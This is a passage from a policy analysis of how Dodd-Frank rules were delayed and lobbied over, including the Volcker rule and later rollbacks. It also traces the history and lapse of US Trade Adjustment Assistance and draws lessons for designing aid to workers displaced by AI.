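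Leaving details to agencies makes a bill easier to pass, because a senator can vote to restrict risky trading without deciding which trades are risky. The disagreement then moves to the agencies, where few voters follow it. About half of the lobbying reports filed between 1998 and 2012 that named a particular bill concerned work done after Congress had passed it, according to research by Hye Young You cited in *Lobbying with Lawyers* (Libgober and Carpenter, 2018).

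### How a statute becomes a rule

Rulemaking is the process by which agencies turn a statute into detailed binding rules. It usually has five steps:

1. The agency's staff study the problem, meet interested parties and draft a proposal.
2. The agency publishes the proposal and invites written comments from anyone who wants to send them.
3. Staff go through the comments, and the agency responds to the main points and publishes a final rule.
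4. Companies get some time to comply, often a year or more.
5. Anyone the rule harms can sue, and a court can strike it down if the agency exceeded its powers or reasoned badly.

The Federal Reserve's cap on debit card fees shows how early regulators make the important choices. When a customer pays by debit card, their bank collects a fee from the sale, and Dodd–Frank required the Fed to keep these fees reasonable. *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking* (Libgober, 2020) describes how the Fed set the cap. In the autumn of 2010, Fed staff surveyed 131 banks, found that the median bank's cost was 12 cents per transaction, and proposed a cap of 12 cents. Several Fed governors, including Chairman Ben Bernanke, had doubts about setting prices at all. The proposal drew 11,000 comments, and a bill to block it came close to passing the Senate. In the final rule, the banks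 won a much higher cap of about 21 cents, the cost at the 80th percentile of the same survey, but the Fed kept the staff's original decision to have a fixed cap.

Three staff members each attended more than half of the meetings that took place during the drafting of the rule, and Bernanke attended one. A company that wants to shape a rule therefore has most to gain from reaching a few specialists before the proposal comes out. Retailers, who had wanted a lower cap, sued after the final rule came out. A judge struck down the rule in 2013, but an appeals court restored it in 2014.

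### How late the rules were

The law firm Davis Polk tracked the rules and published a count each July. Its *Dodd-Frank Two-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2012) put the share of finished rules at 30.9%. The share did not reach 70% until the firm's *Dodd-Frank Progress Report* (2016). The 2015 figures come from MReport's *Dodd-Frank* (2015), a news report on the firm's count.

| July | Rules finished | Share finished | Deadlines passed | Of these, rule still unfinished |
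|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 123 of 398 | 30.9% | 221 | 136 (61.5%) |
| 2013 | 158 of 398 | 39.7% | 279 | 172 (61.6%) |
| 2014 | 208 of 398 | 52.3% | 280 | 127 (45.4%) |
| 2015 | 247 of 390 | 63.3% | 271 | 79 (29.2%) |
| 2016 | 274 of 390 | 70.3% | 271 | 61 (22.5%) |
| 2017 | 280 of 390 | 71.8% | Not given | Not given |

The last column makes the agencies look more punctual than they were. Davis Polk counted a deadline as missed only while the rule was unfinished, so a rule that came out three years late moved from "missed" to "met". Its *Dodd-Frank Three-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2013) listed 107 deadlines as met, and its *Dodd-Frank Four-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2014) listed 153. Only one deadline passed between the two reports, so at least 45 of the 46 rules newly counted as "met" were late.

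According to beSpacific's *Davis Polk* (2013), only 280 of the rules had deadlines, and 279 of those deadlines had passed by the time of the 2013 count. Agencies had still not finished 172 of these rules, so at least 61% of the rules with deadlines were late. For 64 of the 172, the agencies had not even published a proposal.

These counts are rough. Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank's Seventh Anniversary* (2017) calls the counting "more of an art than a science". If five agencies must each adopt a rule, the firm counts five requirements. It also counts a minor reporting form the same as a major limit on trading. The firm revised its total from 398 to 390.

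Some agencies wrote their rules much faster than others. By mid-2014, according to Dodd Frank Update's *Dodd-Frank by the numbers*, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees most derivatives, had finished 50 of its 60 rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock market, had finished 42 of 95.

After Donald Trump's election in November 2016, every financial regulator except the CFPB paused its work on the act. The agencies finished only six more rules in the year to July 2017, and a fifth of the total had not yet been proposed. At that point, delay becomes hard to distinguish from reversal, because an administration that dislikes a law can leave its rules unwritten without a vote in Congress.

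### The Volcker rule

Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, wanted to stop banks from trading on their own account (proprietary trading). A bank's owners keep the profits from such trades, but taxpayers may have to rescue the bank if the losses are large enough. Dodd–Frank banned proprietary trading by banks and limited their investments in hedge funds and private equity funds.

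It is hard to say which trades the ban covers. Suppose a bank buys $50 million of bonds on Monday and sells them at a profit on Thursday. If it bought them because it expected customers to want them, it was acting as a market maker, which the act allows. If it expected the price to rise, it was trading on its own account, which the act bans. The two trades look the same on paper and differ mainly in motive. The act listed nine exceptions to the ban and left five agencies to work out how to tell the difference.

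Krawiec (2013), in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, sets out the timetable in the statute. The agencies fell behind it almost at once:

| Step | Date set by the act | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| Study by the oversight council | January 2011 | January 2011 |
| Proposed rule | None | October 2011 |
| Final rule | October 2011 | December 2013 |
| Ban takes effect | July 2012 | July 2012, with no final rule |
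| Banks must comply | July 2014 | July 2015, later for some older fund investments |

The final rule was 26 months late, but banks had to comply only one year later than Congress had planned. The statute allowed for four of the five years between the signing of the act and compliance. Slow rule-writing therefore accounted for less of the implementation delay than the missed deadline suggests. The banks may still bear some responsibility, since they had lobbied Congress over the statute too.

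Several banks also closed their separate proprietary trading desks before they had to comply with the ban, though these desks had brought in only about 3% of revenue. The delay made the rule stricter in one respect. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades by its London office that it had described as hedges, meaning trades that offset other risks. The final rule required banks to tie each hedge to specific risks.

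### Letters and meetings

Before the agencies drafted the Volcker rule, the oversight council asked the public how to apply it and received about 8,000 letters in 30 days. Krawiec found that 91% of them were versions of one form letter, which three campaign groups had given to their members. Another 515 letters came from individuals who wrote in their own words. Their letters averaged 86 words, and one was the single word "regulate". Most of these people expressed anger at the banks but didn't say how the agencies should define anything. Trade associations' letters averaged about 4,000 words, and the longest ran to 19,500, with legal arguments and data.

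The agencies also published logs of their meetings, including logs from before they proposed a rule, which researchers can rarely see. Between July 2010 and October 2011, financial companies, their trade associations and their law firms made up 93% of the appearances at meetings on the Volcker rule. JPMorgan Chase appeared 27 times, while campaign groups, unions and other outsiders appeared 31 times in total. Twelve of those 31 appearances were by Volcker, the two senators who had sponsored the rule, or their staff. A meeting with several banks counts once for each bank, so the figures overstate the number of separate meetings.

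Krawiec had expected the industry to be more divided. Hedge funds compete with banks' trading desks and might have welcomed a strict ban, but they mostly asked for a narrow rule because they wanted banks to keep investing in them. Large institutional investors, whom the rule's sponsors had hoped to protect from conflicts of interest, hardly took part.

Sunlight Foundation's *What the banks' three-year war on Dodd-Frank looks like* reports a similar result from a wider count, covering meetings on the whole act at the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the CFTC between July 2010 and June 2013. Financial companies and their associations appeared in the logs of 2,118 meetings, and groups in favour of reform in 153, a ratio of 14 to 1. The big banks had the most meetings, with 222 for Goldman Sachs and 207 for JPMorgan Chase. The count excludes the SEC and one other regulator, because their records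 were too poor, and any organisation that appeared fewer than five times.

Reform groups focused on issues whose importance voters could easily understand. They attended 26% of the meetings about setting up the CFPB but none of those listed under derivatives markets and products. The industry won one of its clearest concessions on derivatives. Regulators had proposed to supervise companies dealing in more than $100 million of certain derivatives, but raised the threshold to $8 billion, which exempted 85% of the companies the original plan would have covered. Sunlight blames industry pressure for the change.

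However, meeting counts are weak evidence of influence. There are far more financial companies than reform groups, and regulators have to ask banks how trading works before they can write rules for it. Krawiec says her data show attempts at influence, not whether they worked.

### What share prices add

Libgober tried to measure what the meetings were worth. He used share prices, as the study of lobbying on Waxman–Markey did, but followed them minute by minute. He collected 904 logs of meetings at the Federal Reserve and 7,709 comment letters, and established exactly when the Fed announced 52 proposed rules and 37 final ones. For each proposal, he compared listed companies that had met Fed officials beforehand with competitors that had not lobbied on it. He also matched each company with its closest competitor by size, political spending, the number of lawyers among its directors and managers,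 and the number of analysts who followed its shares.

Some shares move much more than others on an ordinary day, so he scaled each price change by the share's normal movement:

Y = (Pₜ − P₀) / (σ√t)

Here P₀ is the price at the announcement, Pₜ is the price t minutes later, and σ is how much the price typically moves in one minute. If a share typically moves 2 cents in a minute, its typical movement over an hour is 2 × √60, or about 15.5 cents. A rise of 8 cents in that hour would give a Y of about 0.5.

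Shares in the companies that had met officials rose by about half of a normal movement after a proposal came out, while those of their closest competitors rose by between a quarter and a third. In total, the companies that had met officials gained over $4 billion in the first half hour and over $10 billion within three hours. Because their closest competitors also gained, the difference between the two groups' gains is a better guide to what the meetings might have been worth. Libgober puts that difference at between $1.5 billion and $5 billion.

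Written comments seem to have earned much less. When the Fed announced final rules, companies that had commented did no better than their closest competitors that had not. The earlier paper by Libgober and Carpenter put the gains associated with banks' comments at $3.2–7 billion, but it did not make this comparison. Comments do have some use, though. Libgober read 215 letters from listed companies and checked the first three requests in each. About three-quarters of the companies got at least part of what they asked for, but only 5% got all of it. Libgober and Carpenter cite a press report that one law firm charged about $100,000 for a 17-page letter, a small sum for a bank with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake.

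The study cannot show that the meetings caused the gains. Companies choose whether to meet officials, and those that expect to benefit from a rule may be keener to meet them. Investors may also have feared something worse and bought shares in relief, which would explain why companies that had done nothing gained too. However, if one company's lobbying helps its competitors, comparing them understates the effect of lobbying. The study also leaves out private companies and rules announced outside trading hours.

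More importantly here, the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of delay, because a company's shares might rise when a rule is milder than investors expected, or clearer, or later. The evidence that banks wanted delay comes from their letters. Libgober found that many companies asked for later starting dates or more time to comment, and that agencies often granted the extra time to comment. A bank that earns $20 million a month from a practice the rule will ban gains $120 million from a six-month delay, even if the final rule is just as strict.

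Dodd–Frank required regulators to restrict bonuses that encourage bankers to take excessive risks. The agencies proposed a rule in 2011, banks objected, and nearly ten years after the act the rule was still not final. The bonus rule fits the same-position claim better than the Volcker rule does, because the agencies finished the Volcker rule even though banks fought it hard.

### Other reasons for the delay

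The rules were difficult to write, and many needed several agencies to agree. The Washington Examiner's *Six years later, 70 percent of Dodd-Frank rules written* (2016) lists complexity, coordination between agencies and political obstacles among the reasons for the slow pace. Each of the five agencies writing the Volcker rule could hold up the other four, so the rule still faced veto points after Congress passed the Act.

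The SEC and the CFTC also needed more staff to carry out the act, but Republicans, nearly all of whom had voted against it, won the House in November 2010 and fought over the agencies' budgets. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner quoted by the Sunlight Foundation, blamed lobbying, lawsuits and politicians who had tried to cut off funding, and he also thought regulators had become too nervous about finishing rules.

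The agencies had some reason to fear lawsuits. In July 2011, an appeals court struck down an SEC rule on the election of company directors because the agency had not analysed the costs properly. The US Chamber of Commerce and another business group had brought the case. In September 2012, another court threw out the CFTC's limits on speculation in commodities, and the agency did not finish a replacement until October 2020. A rule written in a hurry can therefore take effect much later than one written carefully. But business groups brought both cases, so the risk of lawsuits is itself partly a form of pressure from organised interests.

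The CFTC's record suggests that none of these obstacles was decisive. It finished 83% of its rules within four years, against 44% at the SEC, even though it was short of staff, derivatives were the main subject of most big banks' meetings, and it lost a major court case. Gary Gensler, its chairman until early 2014, pushed hard for quick results, and determined leadership may have mattered as much as the amount of lobbying.

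Although regulators were slow to finish the rules, they succeeded fairly quickly in getting the largest US banks to hold much more capital. A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have at stake, which absorbs losses first. A bank with $100 of loans and $5 of capital becomes insolvent if it loses more than $5, while one with $12 of capital can survive more than twice that loss. At the largest US banks, the main measure of capital rose from about 5.5% of risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to about 12.5% at the end of 2016. The rise began before Dodd–Frank, when the Fed used its existing powers to run stress tests, which assess whether banks could survive a deep recession. Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reports that the banks' capital fell less in the June 2026 test than in any since the Fed reformed the tests in 2020.

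### The reversals

By July 2015, opponents of the act had introduced 139 bills to amend or repeal parts of it, according to MReport, but only five had become law. One of the five passed in December 2014, when Congress used a spending bill to cut back a provision that would have moved some derivatives trading out of insured banks. Congress passed the first broad rollback in May 2018.

| | Dodd–Frank Act | Volcker rule |
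|---|---|---|
| Problem widely recognised | September 2008 | September 2008 |
| Proposed | June 2009 | January 2010 |
| Enacted | July 2010 | July 2010 |
| In operation | In stages; 72% of rules finished by July 2017 | July 2015 |
| Weakened | December 2014 and May 2018 | May 2018 |

Under the original act, banks with more than $50 billion in assets faced stricter supervision. The 2018 law raised the threshold to $250 billion but let the Fed keep stricter rules for banks above $100 billion. It also exempted most banks with less than $10 billion from the Volcker rule. Seventeen members of the Senate's Democratic caucus voted for it, so polarisation did not stop Congress from weakening the original act. Many of the banks that benefited were small or regional, which made them easier for Democrats to defend than a bank like Goldman Sachs.

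Regulators then loosened the Volcker rule further. ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Issue Volcker Rule Overhaul Proposal* (2018) reports their plan to simplify compliance. GlobalCapital's *Volcker rule undergoes slimming regime* describes a version that tied the heaviest requirements to a threshold of $20 billion in trading assets. The agencies adopted that version in 2019, four years after banks first had to comply with the rule.

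Silicon Valley Bank, a lender to technology companies, had asked Congress to raise the $50 billion threshold. The bank grew to more than $200 billion in assets and failed in March 2023, after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day. The Fed's review attributed the failure to the bank's managers and slow supervisors, but also found that the 2018 law, and the way the Fed had applied it, had lowered standards and made supervisors less assertive. The earlier rules would have required the bank to hold more assets it could sell quickly. Defenders of the law reply that the Fed's stress tests at the time assumed falling interest rates, and that no ordinary reserve would have covered the loss of a quarter of deposits in a day.

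Any competent supervisor could have seen the bank's basic mistake, with or without the 2018 law. But stricter rules would probably have exposed the weakness earlier, and the Fed could have kept many of those rules for a bank of that size.

The failure led to a short-lived push for tougher rules. In 2023, regulators proposed to raise large banks' capital requirements by about 16%. Banks campaigned against the plan, and in 2024 the Fed estimated that a milder version would raise the largest banks' requirements by 9%. Neither version took effect. Fox Rothschild's *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules* (2026) reports that regulators dropped the 2023 plan in March 2026 and started again. The Oklahoma Bankers Association's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026) describes three proposals to lower requirements for banks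 of all sizes. Requirements would fall by 5.2% for regional banks and 7.8% for community banks, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

Regulators finished other changes before and after the March proposals. In November 2025 they relaxed a limit on how much the largest banks can borrow relative to their capital. They also cut an optional capital standard for community banks from 9% to 8%, according to Gibson Dunn's *Monthly Bank Regulatory Report (April 2026)* (2026). In September 2026, the Fed voted 6–1 to average stress test results over two years and seek comments on its models and scenarios each year, according to Campbell's *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026). Averaging makes requirements steadier but does not necessarily lower them. The March proposals were not yet final at the start of December 2026, but Michelle Bowman, the Fed's head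 of supervision, expected to finish the main ones shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

The agencies took five months to get from proposal to final rule when they relaxed the borrowing limit, and 26 months for the Volcker rule. The comparison is not entirely fair, because changing a number in an existing formula is much easier than defining proprietary trading. But it shows that the formal steps of rulemaking need not take years when the agencies' leaders want a change and the industry does not resist it.

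Banks are also less united now that regulators are easing the rules. Volkova (2026), in *Clash of titans*, reports that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported a change to the extra capital charge on the largest banks, while JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America raised concerns about it. A strict Volcker rule threatened all of these banks, but a change in a formula can favour one bank's business over another's.

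Policy drift can also make a rule stricter, since a fixed threshold of $50 billion covers more banks as prices rise and the economy grows. Bowman says some of the Fed's thresholds have not changed in four decades, and the Fed is working on a plan to adjust them every five years. Small banks, unlike most people on capped benefits, have trade associations that can ask for an update.

### Drafting a law for displaced workers

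A law that offered wage insurance to workers "displaced by AI" could run into the same problem as the Volcker rule, because eligibility would depend on the employer's motive. Suppose a company buys an AI system, loses a large customer and closes a call centre in the same month. Its workers would qualify only if the company closed the centre because of AI. An agency would have to decide what evidence counts, who has to provide it and how to settle disputes between employers and workers. If employers paid a charge for each such layoff, they would have good reason to meet the agency's staff early and argue for a narrow definition. Congress could avoid much of this by covering any long-serving worker who loses a job, whatever the cause. That would cost more, but the agency would have far fewer rules to write.

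Banks closed trading desks before the Volcker rule was final because they knew roughly what it would require, but a laid-off worker can't pay rent with a benefit whose rules are still at the proposal stage. An adaptation law should therefore specify in the statute how large the benefit is and who qualifies, and assign payment to an agency that already pays people and has the money to hire staff.

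A deadline alone would not be enough, since agencies missed most of the deadlines in Dodd–Frank. Congress could add a default that takes effect if the agency is late. In 1984 it told the Environmental Protection Agency to set standards for hazardous waste, with a ban on putting the waste in landfill if the agency missed its deadlines. If a wage insurance rule were late, the scheme could cover every laid-off worker who qualifies for unemployment benefits until the agency finished the rule. Employers who wanted a narrower scheme would then have a reason to help the agency finish on time.

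## US aid for workers displaced by trade

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) was a US federal programme for people who lost their jobs to imports or because their employer moved production abroad. Congress created it in 1962 and let it lapse in 2022. It is the closest precedent for aid to workers displaced by AI, because it offered much the same help: retraining, income support and, for older workers, wage insurance. It did not reach most of the people who lost their jobs when Chinese imports surged after 2000. A rival to the lobbying explanation is that aid can fail because hardly anyone with influence needs it to succeed. TAA's history is a test of this explanation, because no industry fought the programme the way banks fought the Volcker rule.

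### A bargain for freer trade

The economist Nicholas Kaldor argued in 1939 that freer trade could leave everyone better off if the winners compensated the losers. Suppose cheaper imported shoes save consumers $100 million and cost shoe workers $40 million in wages. If the government taxes consumers $50 million and gives it to the workers, both groups are better off. But consumers benefit from the cheaper shoes even if the workers are never compensated.

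*Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) traces Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) to 1954, when the head of the steelworkers' union proposed it to a presidential commission, which rejected it by 16 votes to 1. John F. Kennedy, then a senator, introduced a similar bill, and promising such a programme helped him win union backing for his 1960 presidential campaign. As president, he wanted the power to cut tariffs. TAA was part of the package that secured labour's support for the tariff talks that followed, according to *Costs and Benefits of Trade Adjustment Assistance* (Aho and Bayard, 1984). *Trade Adjustment Assistance Under the U.S. Trade Act of 1974* (1980) lists three goals for TAA: to ease workers' transition, to compensate them and to "bleed political pressure for protectionism".

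The aid programme helped no workers in its first seven years. To qualify, workers had to show that a trade agreement had increased imports and that those imports were the major cause of their job loss. Congress had tightened this wording during negotiations, the commission that judged the claims interpreted it even more strictly, and the White House did little about it. The first approvals came in November 1969.

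Congress loosened the test in 1974, again as part of a bargain over the president's trade powers. Imports now needed only to have "contributed importantly" to the layoffs, and officials had 60 days to decide. They approved 1.3 million workers for aid between 1975 and 1981, nearly 700,000 of them in 1980. President Reagan then persuaded Congress to cut the benefits, and the approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in the next two years. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that Congress also tightened the test in 1981, requiring imports to matter at least as much as any other cause. Congress later restored the looser wording.

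| | Trade Adjustment Assistance |
|---|---|
| Problem widely recognised | 1960 |
| Proposed | January 1962 |
| Enacted | October 1962 |
| In operation | November 1969 |
| Weakened | 1981 and July 2021; closed to new workers in July 2022 |

A union leader's rejected proposal could date recognition of the problem to 1954, but it is no better evidence of wide recognition than Bill Gates's proposal for a robot tax. Whichever date is used, the law passed quickly by the standards of climate policy, but it took much longer to implement than the Volcker rule.

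### How workers qualified and what they got

Workers could not apply one by one. A group of at least three, their employer, their union or a state agency had to file a petition with the Department of Labor within a year of the layoff. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, describes what happened next. An investigator in Washington asked the company for confidential information, by subpoena if necessary, and looked for one of three things:

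- Imports had reduced the company's sales.
- The company had moved production abroad.
- The company was a supplier or customer of another business that had lost sales to imports or moved production abroad.

If the investigator approved the petition, everyone who lost a job at that workplace within about three years could claim aid, including people who had not signed.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022) describes the programme's benefits. The programme paid for training and gave trainees weekly income support for up to 130 weeks, including any weeks on ordinary unemployment benefits. Workers aged 50 or over could instead take a worse-paid job and receive half the difference in pay, up to $10,000 over two years. A worker whose pay fell from $48,000 to $36,000 a year would have reached that limit, since half the difference over two years was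 $12,000. According to Hyman, a worker in training received on average about $10,000 a year in tuition and $15,000 a year in income support.

### The China trade shock

The surge in Chinese imports tested the programme more severely than anything before it. The US granted China permanent normal trade relations in 2000, and China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) describes the economic upheaval that followed in places that relied on manufacturing.

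The same three economists had set out their method in an earlier study, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*. They divided the country into 722 local labour markets and calculated how exposed each was to Chinese competition:

exposure of area i = Σⱼ (Lᵢⱼ / Lⱼ) × (ΔMⱼ / Lᵢ)

Lᵢⱼ is the number of workers in industry j in the area, Lⱼ is the number in that industry nationwide, ΔMⱼ is the growth in US imports from China in that industry, and Lᵢ is the area's total workforce. Suppose imports of Chinese furniture grow by $1 billion, and an area with 50,000 workers has 5% of the country's furniture jobs. Its share of the growth is $50 million, or $1,000 per worker. Imports can also rise because Americans are buying more, so the economists used China's exports to other rich countries to isolate the growth caused by changes in China.

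They attributed a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese imports. Each extra $1,000 of exposure per worker reduced wage income by about $549 a year per working-age adult and raised government payments by about $58 a year per resident. Very little of that $58 came from TAA:

| Payment | Yearly rise per resident for each $1,000 of exposure | Statistically significant at the 5% level? |
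|---|---|---|
| TAA | $0.23 | No |
| Unemployment benefits | $3.42 | No |
| Federal income assistance | $7.20 | Yes |
| Disability benefits | $8.40 | Yes |
| Retirement benefits | $10.00 | No |
| Medical benefits | $18.27 | No |
| All payments to individuals | $57.73 | Yes |

Disability payments rose more than 30 times as much as payments from Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). Most people who go on disability benefits stay on them until they retire or die, so in many places the main federal response to import competition was to support people outside the workforce rather than help them back into it. The TAA figure is rough because it was estimated by dividing state payments among local areas. But TAA cost only about $2 per US resident in 2007, so more precise local data would not make the figure large.

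Leibenluft compares TAA's reach with an estimate that the China shock eliminated as many as 2 million jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training. The comparison is loose, since the job losses were spread over more than three years and some workers on TAA had lost their jobs to imports from countries other than China. Even so, TAA clearly missed most of the people affected.

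The rules of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) excluded many workers hurt by trade. When a furniture factory closed, its workers could petition for aid, but the staff of the diner across the road could not, even though trade could lower their wages too. Autor and colleagues found that wages outside manufacturing fell by about 0.8% for each $1,000 of import exposure per worker. Until 2009, service workers could not qualify at all. This was a case of policy drift, because the rules stayed the same while the economy shifted towards services. Even among workers offered TAA, only 25–45% took it up, according to an estimate cited by Hyman.

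*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that the shock was still lowering employment and incomes in the most exposed areas in 2019, nine years after it had levelled off.

### Whether the aid worked

Most early evaluations of TAA, which Leibenluft reviews, found that it did little for the people it reached. In 1981, researchers at the policy research firm Mathematica compared workers who had started on TAA in 1976 with workers who received only unemployment benefits, and concluded that TAA's services had done little to reduce recipients' losses. A later evaluation of people who received TAA in the late 1980s found that training did not substantially raise their earnings within three years.

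The best-known evaluation, published by Mathematica in 2012, put the programme's net cost to society at $53,802 per participant. After four years, participants had almost caught up with similar unemployed workers in employment and earnings, but had not made up for the income they lost while training.

Workers whose factories closed because of imports may have had worse prospects than the unemployed people they were compared with, even when both had the same age, schooling and past pay. If so, these studies would have underestimated how much TAA helped.

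Hyman got round this problem by using differences between the investigators who judged the petitions. Some approved far more cases than others in the same industry, and the department assigned cases mainly by workload, so whether a group of workers got a lenient or strict investigator was close to chance. For each petition, he measured the investigator's leniency by the share of their other cases they had approved.

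Suppose workers with lenient investigators are 20 percentage points more likely to be approved than those with strict ones, and later earn $1,000 more on average. Only a fifth of the workers with lenient investigators owe their approval to the investigator, so the average gain for that fifth is $1,000 divided by 0.2, or $5,000. The actual method also adjusts for industry and the investigators' experience.

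Hyman linked the petitions to earnings records for about 300,000 workers. Those who retrained gave up about $10,000 in earnings during training, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who had not retrained. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more.

By the tenth year, however, the two groups were earning the same amount. The gain faded only in states where training was short, and Hyman suspects that the skills went out of date. Between 2001 and 2007, the most common occupations people trained for included computer operator, office clerk and transcribing-machine operator, and software has since taken over much of this work.

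Differences in timing help reconcile the two sets of results. The 2012 evaluation followed people for four years, which left little time for the benefits of a two-year course to appear, while Hyman followed workers for ten. Participants in the 2012 study had lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006, so many of them finished training during the worst recession in decades, while the workers they were compared with could look for jobs before it began.

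Hyman's approach accounts better for differences between workers, but his estimate applies to borderline petitions, on which investigators could disagree. He could match only about 13% of the petitioning workplaces, and these were typically stand-alone factories in rural areas. He puts the return on the programme's total cost at between 0% and 9.1% a year, a range he considers conservative. At the bottom of that range, the extra earnings would only just cover the cost of the training.

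The evidence for wage insurance is more encouraging. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people just old enough to qualify with people just too young. Eligible workers found jobs sooner and earned about $18,000 more over four years. The extra tax they paid and the benefits they no longer claimed more than covered the cost of the scheme. Wage insurance therefore seems a better model than retraining for older workers, at least where other jobs are available.

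### How the programme ended

The 2015 law that last renewed TAA also set its end date. According to the Congressional Research Service, the rules tightened automatically on 1 July 2021. Service workers lost their eligibility again, and workers whose employer had moved production abroad generally qualified only if it had moved to a country with a US free trade agreement, which excluded China. On 1 July 2022, the Department of Labor had to stop approving petitions.

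Some workers lost benefits they had already been promised. The Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025) explains that members of an approved group could not claim if they still had their jobs when the program terminated. About 1,925 employees at the appliance maker Electrolux in Tennessee were in this position.

Petitions kept arriving, and by March 2025 the department held 1,147 that it could not investigate, covering 192,296 workers. These numbers come from the petitions, and some workplaces appear twice. Between 1974 and 2016, the department approved petitions covering about 63% of the workers who sought help. At that rate, roughly 120,000 of those waiting would have qualified.

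TAA remained closed in 2026. According to the Department of Labor's *Important Notices*, still in force in September, the department cannot accept new petitions and has shut down the system that gave the public access to petitions. The Trump administration has proposed ending what is left of the programme.

### Opposition or neglect

Leibenluft writes that conservatives and business groups resisted expanding TAA, calling it wasteful and fearing that it would lead to a larger welfare state. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* used the 2012 evaluation to argue that Congress should let the programme expire. But none of these opponents stood to lose much money. Congress set aside $540 million for TAA in 2022, less than $2 per US resident, and paid for it from general funds rather than a tax on importers. Employers filed 36% of all petitions, which suggests that many found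 the programme useful.

The programme's supporters were also half-hearted. Union leaders began calling it "burial insurance" because they wanted to save the jobs rather than compensate people for losing them. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, opposed the programme for a time in the 1970s. Presidents and members of Congress paid it "lip service", in the words of Japan SPOTLIGHT (2025), and usually renewed it in laws that gave the president more power to cut tariffs.

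This arrangement worked only while presidents wanted trade promotion authority, under which Congress votes on a trade agreement without amending it. Congress renewed that authority alongside TAA in 2015. The authority expired on 1 July 2021, the day the cutback in TAA took effect, and President Biden did not ask Congress to renew it. Biden supported TAA, but he no longer had to offer it in exchange for votes on a trade deal.

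The House still passed two bills that would have extended the programme to 2028. The first, the Build Back Better Act of November 2021, was a huge package of social and climate spending. It stalled in the Senate over its size and cost, and Democrats later cut it down to the Inflation Reduction Act. The second, passed in February 2022, dealt mainly with competition from China, and Congress eventually replaced it with a narrower law centred on subsidies for computer chips. TAA was a small item in both bills, and neither of the smaller laws included it.

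Neglect explains the lapse of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) better than lobbying does. Opposition probably did matter, since Republican senators could have filibustered a standalone renewal bill and somebody may have worked quietly against renewal. But there was no equivalent of the oil companies or the banks, and TAA fits neither the same-actors claim nor the same-position claim. Opponents did not have to win a vote, because the programme would end unless Congress renewed it, as with the enhanced health insurance subsidies that lapsed at the end of 2025.

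Congress can renew trade programmes without a new trade deal. Law360's *US Extends Trade Programs With African Countries, Haiti* reports that a funding bill signed in September 2026, with support from both parties, extended duty-free access for those countries until the end of 2028. Now that Democrats have won Congress, trade powers may also return to the agenda, which could give Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) another chance at renewal. *Democrats won Congress. Now they must win back trade policy* (LeClercq, 2026) argues that taking back control of tariffs will not be enough.

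A president needed votes in Congress to cut tariffs, so unions could ask for something in return. Supporters of aid for workers displaced by AI would start without even this leverage, because a company can replace its staff with AI without Congress's approval. Supporters could bargain only if the AI industry wanted a law of its own, such as one overriding state rules on AI. This might get an aid programme passed, but the industry would have little reason to defend the programme once it had its law.

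### Proving why a job was lost

TAA's investigators could look up imports in customs records. If a shoe factory's sales fell by 30% while imports of similar shoes doubled, the link was at least plausible. Investigators of AI layoffs would have no comparable record of AI use. Falling sales would also be a poor test, because a company that replaces half its support staff with software may be selling more than before.

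Even with trade data, investigators disagreed enough that two similar groups of workers from the same industry could get different decisions depending on who read their petition. Hyman's study relies on these differences. An AI programme that used the same kind of test would probably be even more arbitrary. It would also miss people whom companies would have hired if not for AI.

The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, has proposed extending TAA to workers displaced by technology, with eligibility based partly on a list of affected occupations kept by the Department of Labor. A list would make decisions faster and more consistent. But it could cover a translator who lost her job because of a merger and exclude a warehouse clerk replaced by AI, depending on which occupations were listed. The department would also have to keep the list current, and AI's abilities change much faster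 than patterns of trade.

Others would help displaced workers regardless of why they lost their jobs. President Nixon proposed in 1973 to phase out TAA in favour of better unemployment benefits for everyone, and the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist think tank, has discussed aid that does not depend on the cause of displacement. Leibenluft suggests making most aid universal, with extra support for people who face particular difficulties because of AI. He points out that it would be perverse to give a well-paid worker displaced by AI much more than a low-paid worker who lost her job for another reason. The Senate Finance Committee's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), a Democratic bill, would similarly pay wages to people in retraining and reform ordinary unemployment benefits.

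Some of the money for universal aid would go to people who would soon have found work anyway. But Trade Adjustment Assistance officials spent years screening out people who had lost their jobs for reasons other than trade, and as a result they turned away or never reached many workers displaced by trade. A universal programme would also have far more recipients, in every state and industry, so Congress might find it harder to let their benefits lapse.

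## Emergency unemployment benefits in the 2020 pandemic

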